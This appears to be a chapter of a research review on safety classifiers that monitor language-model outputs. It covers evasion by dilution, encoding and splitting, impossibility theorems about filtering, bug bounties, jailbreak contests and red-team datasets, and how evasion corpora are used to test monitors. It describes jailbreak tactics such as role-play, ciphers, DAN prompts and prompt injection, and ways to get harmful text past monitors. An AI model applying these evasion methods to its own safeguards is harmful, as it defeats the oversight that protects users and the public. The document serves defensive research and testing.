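Teaching a classifier this distinction takes matched safe and unsafe examples. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The false-positive rate halved, but recall (the share of harmful answers caught) fell by 17 percentage points. The classifier had begun to treat whole topics as safe. For their later corrective data, they paired safe and unsafe answers of similar vocabulary and length, so that only the presence of practical help separated the two.

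Some of the remaining errors reflect disagreement about where the line should be. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors from an intermediate version of HaloGuard and attributed 18.1% partly or wholly to disagreement over policy and 19.4% to wrong labels in the benchmarks. They were judging their own product, so they may have overstated these shares. Still, more training cannot settle cases where reasonable people disagree about whether an explanation is detailed enough to be dangerous.

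### Surrounding harmful text with harmless text

Harmless text before or around the harmful part can dilute the evidence, or push the harmful part beyond the length that the classifier handles well. This makes the answer longer, but the model doesn't have to disguise what it writes, so the answer's accuracy should suffer less than it does with a code or an encoding.

An earlier version of HaloGuard could miss harmful text that followed an opening refusal or a long stretch of harmless filler. To address the first problem, the developers trained the classifier on answers that refuse and then comply. For answers longer than its 2,048-token training limit, HaloGuard now scores one window from the beginning and another from the end. Together the windows cover roughly twice the training length, and still longer answers would need more windows.

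Acting on the highest score largely avoids dilution, but length can still cause other problems, and tests don't always cover long exchanges. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens when they compared probes and text classifiers on stored attacks.

Even a classifier that catches the harmful part of a response lets some of it through before flagging it. If an operator can't accept this for the most serious topics, Lenin and colleagues advise holding back a short buffer of text before displaying it. The operator can then discard the buffer if the classifier flags the response, but the user waits slightly longer for each word.

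### Faults in the software around the classifier

An attacker doesn't need to disguise harmful output if the system fails to block it after the classifier flags it. During the human testing that Sharma and colleagues describe in their 2025 study, one report initially appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful output, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

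The 128 tokens amount to roughly 100 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. No evidence was hidden from the classifier, and the text arrived in plain language at the model's full accuracy, so the participants avoided the usual drawbacks of evasion. A better classifier would not have fixed the fault. The remedy was to check what reaches the user after a flag and fix the code that delivers it, which is ordinary software engineering. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red-teamers should attack the surrounding infrastructure as well as the classifier.

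If a log of evasion attempts recorded only the prompt, the harmful text and whether the attempt succeeded, this case would look like a miss by the classifier. The developer might then retrain the classifier even though it had worked.

### Can a monitor filter by meaning?

Each of these strategies has a defence, but none is complete. Several researchers have tried to prove that a complete defence cannot exist. Their theorems hold under their assumptions, so the dispute is over how well those assumptions fit deployed systems.

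*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with a monitor that must decide whether a program written by the model would behave harmfully. It applies Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the paper accepts that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also rules out only a monitor that never misses harmful code and never blocks harmless code. A monitor that blocked all code would miss no malware but would be useless to programmers, while antivirus software is worth having even though it makes both kinds of error.

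Their other impossibility result covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, and that a transformed harmful answer is still harmful if the user can reverse the transformation. The monitor reads only the output and has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. Under these assumptions, the monitor has to either permit every output or block every output.

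Suppose, for example, that only four outputs are possible, and the operator wants to permit A and B and forbid C and D. A user could have told the model to write A in place of C. The monitor can't distinguish an A that stands for C from an ordinary A, so it has to forbid A. The same argument applies to B, and to longer outputs, where there are vastly more possibilities.

The weakest assumption is that the model can apply any transformation perfectly. Claude Opus 4's losses on GPQA Diamond show that disguises can reduce a model's performance in practice. Glukhov and colleagues reply that a model with access to a code interpreter could transform text without mistakes. That is a fair point, but the model would normally have to pass the plain answer to the interpreter, where another monitor could read it.

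An attacker also can't easily choose a transformation that disguises a harmful answer as a convincing harmless one without knowing the answer in advance. Encryption works on any text, but its output looks like gibberish. An operator can block gibberish, though this also means refusing some legitimate encoded text. The researchers say this result does not apply to exchange classifiers, which consider the input and output together, so it is an argument only against relying on output-only classifiers. They didn't consider methods that read the model's internal representations, such as activation probes.

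Splitting is a more general problem because it can defeat any monitor that judges one exchange at a time. Glukhov and colleagues show that any text can leak through even a monitor that permits only two different outputs. One output can stand for 0 and the other for 1, so a user with enough separate conversations could collect a whole answer bit by bit. The model would have to follow the scheme without error, and the input check would have to fail to detect it. The attack would also be slow. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 conversations, and an account that opened thousands of near-identical conversations would be easy to spot.

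The researchers concede that splitting is often impractical, since the user has to know how the pieces fit together. For example, any dangerous text can be split into harmless letters, but a user can't reassemble them without already knowing what the text says. They conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, using access controls and user monitoring, instead of expecting a better classifier to solve it.

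### The price of limiting what harmless answers reveal

In their 2024 study, Glukhov and colleagues ask what a guarantee against splitting would cost. They suppose that a defence limits the expected leakage from any single answer to ε, using the leakage measure from their experiment. They then prove a limit for k answers:

total leakage ≤ kε + D

The term D accounts for dependence between the answers. It is zero if, given what the attacker already believes, the answers are independent or the model's output is fully determined. Under the theorem, a limit on each answer also limits the total. But the total limit grows with every question, so an operator who expects many questions has to make ε very small.

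The researchers describe a simple defence that achieves such a limit. It returns the real answer with probability t and otherwise a safe reply, such as an empty one. To keep leakage within ε, it sets t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage from any single answer, capped at 1. If that largest leakage is 0.5 and the operator wants to keep the total over 100 independent questions to 0.5, then ε is 0.005 and t is 0.01. The system would then withhold 99% of answers. If blank replies are worthless to users, the system keeps only 1% of its usefulness wherever it applies the defence.

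A further theorem shows that any defence that guarantees the limit ε also caps what a legitimate user can learn from an answer. The cap is ε plus two allowances. The first is for how much of the user's question would remain open to someone who knew the answer to the harmful question, and the second is for how far the reply steers an attacker towards permitted conclusions. A historian asking about medieval trade might lose nothing, because the harmful question has no bearing on theirs. A vaccine researcher whose question overlaps heavily with a weapon-maker's has a much lower cap.

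The theorem therefore shows a severe trade-off between protection and usefulness only where legitimate and harmful questions overlap, and only for a defence that offers a worst-case guarantee. It does not show that all protection makes a model less useful. Calculating ε would require the operator to know what every possible attacker already believes. Deployed monitors offer no worst-case guarantee, so they avoid the full loss of usefulness but leave some leakage unmeasured.

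### Harm that no efficient filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their results on computing time. They rely on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. The version they use requires calculating:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large prime numbers, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows the two primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square the number t times in succession, and using more computers at once doesn't make this faster.

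Their main theorem concerns filters on prompts. The researchers prove that for any source of innocent prompts with enough variety, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts for it such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. They construct an adversarial prompt by encrypting a harmful request with the solution to a time-lock puzzle and hiding the result in the random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but a much faster filter does not.

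The result also holds for filters that run longer than the model if the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Ball and colleagues obtain a related result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

These theorems all prove that a model with this weakness exists. They don't show that any deployed model has it, and the researchers accept that their constructed models' behavior is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016, an attacker stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a contract flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

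It is realistic to assume that the classifier has less computing power than the model. An ordinary disguise that the model can decode and the classifier can't would exploit this gap without any cryptography. However, the main theorem covers only the prompt. If the model decodes the request and answers in plain language, an output classifier can read the answer.

Ball and colleagues therefore prove a separate theorem for output filters. They show that for every model there is a second model, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by some standard but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. The proof again hides the harm behind a time-lock puzzle, but this puzzle is so long that no efficient program can solve it.

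The proof depends on an "oracle" that decides whether each output is harmful by solving the puzzle. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it. The researchers interpret the oracle as the outside world, where the consequences of an output eventually appear. They give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A filter might not flag such a plan.

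Instructions for making a weapon are different, because a person has to be able to read and follow them. If extracting the harmful message takes an impossibly long computation, the user can't extract it either, unless somebody gives them a shortcut. The output theorem is therefore a serious warning about harms that are hard to recognise, but a weaker one about the misuse that most output monitors are meant to stop. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

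They conclude that no filter outside a model's architecture and weights can make the model safe. This conclusion doesn't directly cover activation probes, because they read the model's internals. But the theorems don't show that probes are secure either.

### Making evasion expensive

A monitor can be useful without stopping every attack. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help with a weapon only if it meets three demanding conditions. Its information must be reliable, because the user can't check it. It must help with the great majority of the questions that come up, and its answers must be detailed and specific. A monitor that undermines any of these conditions reduces the danger, even if some harmful text gets through.

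Evading a classifier often makes the answer harder for a non-expert to obtain or use. A disguised answer is less accurate, and the non-expert can't tell which parts are wrong. Splitting a task into harmless questions takes knowledge that a non-expert may not have. The impossibility results don't rule out a defence that relies on these difficulties, because they concern whether some harmful output can get through. They mostly don't cover how much effort it takes to obtain such output or whether the recipient can use it.

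Stronger classifiers can also make jailbreaks take longer to find. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, red-teamers found four jailbreaks that got a system with separate input and output classifiers to answer all the target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. These took an average of 27 hours each, by the testers' own estimates. Against the exchange classifier they found one, after 100 hours, though a single jailbreak gives a rough indication at best of the time needed. They found none against the final system, which combined a probe with a text classifier, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

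Making evasion harder does less to stop an expert, who can correct a flawed answer and knows which questions to ask. And if someone finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, others can skip the search and use it until the developer finds out and closes the gap.

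## How is evasion data collected from people, and what do they try?

How much effort it takes to evade a monitor depends on what people try. Researchers collect evasion attempts mainly by searching ordinary chat logs, copying prompts that users share online, paying outsiders through bug bounties, holding public competitions and hiring professional red teams. Each method yields an evasion corpus, a stored collection of attempts with their outcomes.

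| Source | Who takes part | What earns them money | What they know of the defence | Feedback | How success is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Ordinary users, few of them attackers | Nothing | What they notice from refusals and blocks | The chatbot's reply | Classifiers that researchers run afterwards |
| Community prompts | Users who share prompts online | Usually nothing | Other users' experience | Replies from the chatbot and from other users | The poster's own claim, unless a researcher tests it |
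| Bug bounties | Applicants vetted by the developer | Detailed answers to a fixed list of questions | Sometimes the system's architecture | Sometimes which answers passed | A rubric, usually applied by a language model |
| Public competitions | Anyone who signs up | Passing levels or breaking models | The task, and sometimes the exact target | An automatic verdict during the contest | Automated graders |
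| Professional red teams | Experienced testers | Their work | Practice on similar systems, without access to the internals | The model's replies, often within a time limit | Human reviewers, sometimes with a classifier |

How evasion data is collected affects what it contains. A bounty hunter has little reason to improve an answer that already earns the full reward, and an ordinary user may give up after one refusal.

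### Chat logs and shared prompts

Chat logs show what people do when nobody has asked them to attack. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched for jailbreaks in WildChat and a similar public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. They took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. To remove plain harmful requests, they sent each prompt to a small model with light safety training and kept only those that got a harmful answer, which left about 16,850 prompts.

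The researchers read about 200 of the prompts themselves and listed 35 tactics. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for those tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt. The researchers grouped these uses into 5,688 clusters of similar meaning. Users changed the style, format, genre and supposed context of their requests, usually several at once. Some tactics, such as treating the request as a joke, were missing from earlier systematic lists.

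The prompts that circulate in online communities are about as elaborate as those in chat logs. Shen and colleagues (2023) compiled a collection of them, including the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family, which tells the model to play a character without restrictions. Jiang and colleagues analysed 666 prompts from this collection and found 510 clusters of tactics, with an average of 6.57 tactics per prompt, compared with 6.26 in chat logs. They describe the logs as the richer source, but this is at least partly because their sample of logs was 25 times larger.

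Both collections are now out of date, because tactics change along with models and monitors. The study of the logs also included only conversations that a moderation tool had flagged, so it omits any attack that fooled the tool completely.

### The 2024 bounty

Logs rarely show how a determined person attacks a particular monitor. To find out, Anthropic ran a two-month bounty on its prototype classifiers in 2024 through HackerOne, which manages such programmes. Sharma and colleagues describe the bounty in unusual detail.

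About 800 people applied, and Claude 3 Opus scored their applications for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest-scoring applicants and six people it had found in other ways, 405 in all. They included academics, experienced contractors, full-time bounty hunters and newcomers, and most had tried to jailbreak a model before. Only 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered at least three blocks.

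Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high on the rubric as an unguarded model's answer. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed and try once more, but they never saw the scores. They also had to supply decoded versions of any disguised answers, so the grader could read them, and message identifiers, so Anthropic could check the reports against its records.

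Participants submitted 113 reports. HackerOne's reviewers ruled 17 inapplicable, and the researchers dropped nine that attacked the wrong subject and two that later versions had replaced. No report contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give, so the programme produced no universal jailbreak. When the researchers required about the same detail as an unguarded model and combined each person's reports, the most successful participant had got answers to six questions.

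The questions varied greatly in difficulty. Of the 85 remaining reports, only four (about 5%) answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 (more than 35%) answered the easiest. The choice of questions can therefore make the same monitor look strong or weak. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered.

In the best reports, participants mainly either reworded a harmful question as an innocent one on a related subject or obtained very long answers that earned rubric points through volume. None of the successful attacks used established universal jailbreaks that keep the request openly harmful. When the researchers read high-scoring answers, they found that many were less dangerous than their scores suggested because they gave an attacker too little context to act on.

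The researchers conclude that attackers targeted the grading, the weakest part of the system. That is a good sign for the classifiers, but some of the effort went into beating the rubric, so the total hours overstate how hard people tried to get truly harmful material past the monitor.

Those hours are an estimate. The researchers divided the programme into short time slots, counted the slots in which each person sent at least one query, and multiplied by the length of a slot. With half-hour slots, someone who sent queries at 9:05, 9:20 and 11:10 would get credit for one hour. They chose the slot length by matching the totals to the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey.

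The mean estimate of participants' total time was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the lower end. If the active participants did nearly all the work, they spent about 26 hours each on average. People may exaggerate their hours in a survey, which would inflate the estimate. Automated querying seems to have had little effect on the estimate, since excluding queries sent faster than a person plausibly could changed the mean by less than 150 hours.

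The main weakness of the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Stopping attacks is far easier at that refusal rate than at one customers would accept. The bounty shows that a very strict monitor withstood a few thousand hours of skilled work by people who wanted the reward.

### A public challenge with faster feedback

In February 2025, Anthropic held a public challenge with eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. The company counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and roughly 3,700 hours of work, or about 11 hours per person. Its chart of the results also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably omits people who tried that level but didn't pass.

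Four entrants passed all eight levels, but only one, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another came close, but had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question and substantially change the attack for some other questions. The remaining two answered every question without a strategy general enough to count as universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the four winning teams received $55,000 in total.

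Faster feedback probably helped participants in the public challenge. They had an automated grader throughout and could rerun it, while bounty participants usually had one retry per report. The challenge also had fewer questions, all from a single field. We therefore can't tell from the two outcomes which set of classifiers was stronger.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to judge about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that a rerun would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. With only four winners, a single wrong verdict could have mattered, so the company regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh level and failed the eighth.

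Anthropic lists four strategies that worked best for the winners: ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier, role-play, innocent substitutes for sensitive words, and prompt injection, which is text written to override the model's instructions. The company does not report how often each strategy failed.

### Bounties and competitions since then

Bounties have become permanent and better paid. In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) now offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats, and gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the live classifiers. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000.

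The programmes also differ in what they accept. Anthropic's bounty takes reports of jailbreaks already circulating in public, so it also collects some community prompts. Anthropic directs reports of ordinary software faults to a separate channel, so the bounty's records may contain few cases like the implementation error that released up to 128 extra tokens in the 2024 bounty. Google's abuse-reporting programme excluded jailbreaks as of July 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025).

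Outsiders see little of what the current bounties collect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI select participants from applicants and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's participants may not publish a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed the weakness. Anthropic may keep, share and publish their data indefinitely. The secrecy prevents working attacks from spreading, but it also means independent researchers must rely on the developer's summary.

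Public competitions reveal more about how people work, although the best-documented recent one tested a different kind of safeguard from output monitors. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with a $40,000 prize pool. Participants hid instructions in emails, files or web pages that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) would read. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, keep its final message from revealing the action. The contest's records show how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt.

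The 464 participants held 271,588 distinct chats with 13 models. They could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for a verdict, and they made 67,634 submissions. The judges accepted 8,648 attacks, a success rate of 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per submission, because participants had already discarded many plainly failed attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report rates per chat, which ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

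Before comparing two monitors, an operator would need to know which of these rates each developer used. The rates also depend on who the attackers are. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a rate averaged over all chats describes neither a typical participant nor the best one.

The contest also gave attackers more information than they would normally have. They saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers hid the models' names and changed the order of the models for each participant, so that attackers would spread their efforts more evenly.

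Gray Swan has repeated the contest, with rounds continuing through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The organisers of the first contest gave developers the attacks on their own models and on open ones, and gave British and American government institutes the full set. They gave the public 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen, partly because these hadn't worked on any of the closed models. A defence tested only on the public attacks is therefore not tested against any that worked on the closed models.

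OpenAI measures success differently in its bounty for agents, where an attack that hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time. This rule helps the company reproduce the fault, but it excludes an attack that works once in ten tries, which could still be useful to someone who can repeat it with little effort.

### What professional red-teamers recorded

A study of professional red-teamers at the data company Scale AI suggests that most human attacks are spread over several messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had the red-teamers attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Most of the red-teamers had worked on at least three leading language models before their release.

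A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. If the result was only partly successful, a second person started over without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and if the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried. GPT-4o then checked the jailbreaks that human reviewers had approved and discarded some of them. The resulting success rates are per request, with up to three professionals trying each one, not per message or per conversation. They would probably be lower if only one person tried each request.

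The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the requests, depending on the defence. Almost 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. None of the defences included a separate guard model, so these figures do not measure how well an output monitor works, but they suggest that a monitor tested only on single prompts would miss much of what skilled people do.

In a separate test, red-teamers attacked a model from which Li and colleagues had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge. The red-teamers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to develop attacks within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit and ended the test after a total of 240 hours of work. The success rate was still lower than on the general requests. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need expertise in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge. A red team without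 biologists may therefore underestimate what a biologist could extract.

The published dataset contains 2,912 prompts from 537 successful jailbreaks, about five prompts per jailbreak. Every entry includes the red-teamer's comments, the time taken and one main tactic. The seven tactics range from asking directly to spreading a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless.

The dataset has three large gaps for anyone testing an output monitor. It leaves out failed attempts, so nobody can calculate each tactic's success rate. The researchers also removed many entries on biological, chemical and computer security, the subjects the strictest monitors cover. Finally, they deleted the models' answers, which are what an output classifier reads. A tester can send the prompts to another model, but that model may refuse or answer differently.

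### What people try most often

A classroom exercise at Sapienza University of Rome did record failed attempts. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva, an Italian model with seven billion parameters. The students worked on nine tasks, including getting harmful information and making the model reveal a hidden word. The researchers labelled all 1,364 dialogues by hand and found that the attack had succeeded in 185 (13.6%).

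| Type of attack | Dialogues | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trigger text found earlier by automated methods | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Gradual escalation, false premises or bad examples | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role-play and fictional or harmless framing | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Distracting or overloading the model | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
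| Claiming special authority | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique, just a direct request | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Role-play and fictional or harmless framing appeared in 51% of the dialogues. Anyone who can write a story can try this, and popular jailbreaks such as DAN have made it familiar. Encoding appeared in only about 10% and had the lowest success rate of the researchers' seven technique families, though direct requests, which used no technique, did even worse.

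The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Three more successes would have lifted encoding above claims of special authority. How the researchers grouped attacks affects the ranking even more. They classify short trigger phrases as encoding, but they counted attacks that mainly used automatically discovered triggers in a separate row. If no dialogue belonged to both rows, merging them would give encoding 25 successes in 190 dialogues, or 13.2%, close to the overall average.

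Most dialogues also combined several techniques. The rows add up to 2,457 labels, almost two per dialogue, so a success credited to role-play may have depended on another technique in the same conversation. Task difficulty also distorts the comparison. On one task, getting around an arbitrary restriction, 48% of attempts succeeded, so a technique that students used mainly on that task would look effective even if it added nothing.

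Labelling tactics is difficult for language models too. The researchers gave GPT-5 their scheme and asked it to identify the techniques in 91 successful dialogues. On average, it found only 26% of the families of techniques that human annotators had marked. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to count tactics in chat logs, so their counts may also miss a lot. However, GPT-4 labelled single prompts and had a worked example, which may have made the task easier.

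### Why common tactics are not always the successful ones

How often people use a tactic depends on what they know and how much trouble it takes. How often it succeeds depends on the target, the task and the skill of the people who choose it. A corpus that stores only successes mixes the two, because:

share of successes = share of attempts × (tactic's success rate / overall success rate)

In the Rome data, role-play and framing account for about 57% of the successes (51.0% × 15.1 / 13.6), and encoding accounts for about 7%. This eightfold difference is mostly because more students tried role-play, whose success rate was only 1.6 times as high as encoding's. Someone who saw only the successful dialogues might conclude that role-play was eight times as effective.

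The defence can change which strategies work best. Minerva had no output classifier, so the students gained nothing by encoding an answer to hide it, and a small model may have struggled to follow the encoding at all. In Anthropic's public challenge, where an output classifier checked the answers, encoding was among the most successful strategies. In the earlier formula, encoding can lower the chance that the model complies with a request but raise the chance that a monitor misses the answer.

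Encoding has an even clearer advantage against simple filters. Bozdemir and Bertollo, in *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, summarise a ten-day contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. Encoding and formatting tricks routinely got past filters that looked for fixed patterns. About a third of the players solved every challenge, while many others solved very few, so a tactic favoured by the first group would have a high success rate partly because of their skill.

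Attackers also change tactics when they learn what a defence reacts to. One of Scale AI's red-teamers found that they needed obfuscation and redefined words much more than usual against a defence that responded to dangerous terms in the model's answers. Another relied heavily on one kind of role reversal against a different defence, but found it almost useless against the next. A table of how often people used each tactic on one system can therefore be a poor guide to what they will try on another.

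*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) examines 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers who have worked against deployed safeguards. Nineteen (68%) use ciphers to disguise both the prompt and the answer, which fits the idea that attackers turn to disguise to get past output classifiers. But the researchers picked the 28 to cover a range of techniques, so this share does not show how often attackers use ciphers.

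The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts single-message attacks into 17 mechanisms and gives each a "prevalence" value, which measures how often the mechanism appears in the evidence used to build the scheme. A mechanism could score highly because researchers find it interesting, even if few users try it.

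## How is an evasion corpus used to test and retrain a monitor?

A developer can use a stored evasion attempt to test a new monitor or to train it, but the same attempt can't serve both purposes well, because a monitor will usually detect an attack it has trained on. A static test replays a fixed set of past attempts against a monitor. Most of the work is in deciding which attempts to include and which the monitor may train on beforehand.

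### From a raw log to a test set

Raw collections contain many duplicates and entries that aren't attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) started with 3,219 prompts from an earlier collection of jailbreaks, and removing duplicates left 2,674. The researchers then dropped more than a thousand role-play stories, most of them written to get explicit content, along with harmful requests that had no jailbreak attached and notes on how to use a prompt. They kept about 900, a third of the deduplicated prompts. A monitor tested on the original set would have been scored on more role-play stories than reusable jailbreaks.

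Duplicate prompts distort a monitor's score because they give popular attacks extra weight. If one prompt accounts for 500 of the 1,000 entries in a corpus, any monitor that catches it will catch at least half of the entries, however badly it does on the others.

The harmless traffic also needs cleaning. Piet and colleagues took roughly 19,700 ordinary prompts from WildChat, read 1,200 that had produced a suspicious answer, and found 54 jailbreaks, or about 0.27% of the total. That is more than the 0.1% of WildChat that Cunningham and colleagues allowed their classifiers to refuse. If a general-purpose monitor flagged all 54 and the tester counted them as false alarms, the tester would have to raise the threshold to meet a 0.1% limit, which would let more attacks through. The problem is probably smaller for Cunningham and colleagues, whose classifiers detect only content related to weapons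 of mass destruction.

The tester then has to label the outcome of each attempt. If the old monitor cut the model's answer short, the tester has to generate the answer again with the monitor switched off. If a newer model refuses a prompt that the older one obeyed, the refusal wrongly counts as a success for the monitor. Activation probes can't score text directly, so the tester has to run each stored exchange through the guarded model to recreate the activations. If a different model wrote the answer, the probe scores activations for text that the guarded model might never have produced.

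Before replaying the evasion corpus, the tester sets the monitor's threshold using harmless traffic. At a refusal rate of 0.1%, only ten of 10,000 harmless conversations score above the threshold, so a few odd ones can shift it noticeably. The tester should also use one threshold throughout. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each of their six benchmarks raised the average F1 score by about three points. A deployed monitor could not match that score, because user requests don't come labeled with the benchmark they resemble.

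The tester then replays the attempts, grades the answers that the monitor let through and counts the misses for each strategy. An overall miss rate can hide a strategy that works nearly every time but appears in only 1% of the corpus.

### What to keep apart

How the corpus is split into training and test data determines what a monitor's score means. The simplest method assigns prompts at random, which tests whether the monitor can recognise new wordings of familiar attacks. This can be an easy test. In the *JailbreaksOverTime* data, about 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts come from only 76 templates, which the researchers paired with different harmful requests. Each template appears about 39 times on average, so a random split would put nearly all the common ones in both the training and test sets, and a detector could score well by memorising them.

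Keeping test prompts out of the training data isn't enough if the two sets are otherwise alike. An early round of corrective training by Lenin and colleagues raised the share of matched answer pairs that HaloGuard judged correctly from 13.9% to 88%, on prompts absent from the training data. On six outside benchmarks, however, the guard's F1 score rose by only 0.16 points. The developers attributed part of this gap to using different models to write the safe and unsafe training answers, so that writing style revealed the label. Human data could have the same flaw if all the attacks come from a bounty and all the harmless exchanges come from ordinary users, because a classifier may learn to recognise bounty hunters instead of attacks.

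Splitting the corpus by attacker puts everything one person wrote in either the training set or the test set. A monitor then can't score well just by having learned one tester's favourite phrases or a long series of small edits to a single prompt. The split doesn't remove tactics that attackers share, since participants read the same forums and may copy the same published jailbreaks.

A split by strategy holds back a whole class of attack, such as encoding, from training to test whether the monitor can catch a kind of attack it has not seen. The result depends on how broadly the tester defines a class. Holding back one cipher while training on ten others is a much easier test than holding back all ciphers. The result also depends on accurate labels. In the Rome student dialogues, GPT-5 found only about a quarter of the technique families that human annotators had marked.

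A split by date trains the monitor on attacks from before a cutoff and tests it on later ones. This comes closest to what a deployed monitor has to do. But old attacks stay in use, so the later data mixes familiar jailbreaks with new ones. The tester can report separate results for attacks that first appeared after the cutoff.

### The split behind Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and text classifiers on roughly 7,000 exchanges produced by red-teamers who had not contributed to classifier training, an example of a split by attacker. They set every classifier's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so none could look more robust just by refusing more. They also used language-model filters to keep refusals from counting as successful attacks.

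About 1.4% of the 7,000 attacks, or roughly 100, got past the best probe. Divided among a few dozen strategies, those misses come to only a handful each, too few to rank the strategies with confidence.

The researchers also used these 7,000 test exchanges to make design choices. They compared loss functions and smoothing windows on them, and when they combined two classifiers, they picked the weighting that gave the lowest attack success rate. Each choice fits the system a little more closely to these exchanges, which somewhat inflates its score on them. The effect of the weighting was probably small, because a plain average of the probe and the larger text classifier did almost as well as the best weighting. A third set of exchanges, kept aside until the design was final, would have shown how much the choices inflated the score.

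Target questions also become less useful with repeated use, so the researchers replaced four of their eight for later rounds of red-teaming. They gave participants the old questions and rubrics for practice, which did not weaken the new test.

### Why replay flatters a new monitor

Even with a perfect split, the stored attempts were made against a different system. Attackers drop what fails and develop what seems to work, so their attempts concentrate on the old monitor's weaknesses. A new monitor will have different weaknesses, which nobody has looked for yet. This is why Sharma and colleagues are cautious about how well their improved classifiers did on queries written against the prototype.

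Suppose attackers have two kinds of disguise, X and Y. Monitor A misses 20% of harmful answers disguised with X and 2% of those disguised with Y. Monitor B misses 2% with X and 20% with Y. People attacking A soon learn that X works better, so they use it in 900 of their 1,000 attempts. People attacking B learn to use Y in the same proportion.

| Invented set of 1,000 harmful answers | A misses | B misses |
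|---|---:|---:|
| Collected from people attacking A (900 X, 100 Y) | 18.2% | 3.8% |
| Collected from people attacking B (100 X, 900 Y) | 3.8% | 18.2% |

A developer replacing A with B would have only the first set. On that set, B would seem to cut misses by almost four-fifths, but once people attacked B directly, it would miss as many attacks as A had. Replaying the second set against A would expose the problem, because each monitor looks better on attacks aimed at the other. Developers can run this check whenever they have fresh attempts against both versions.

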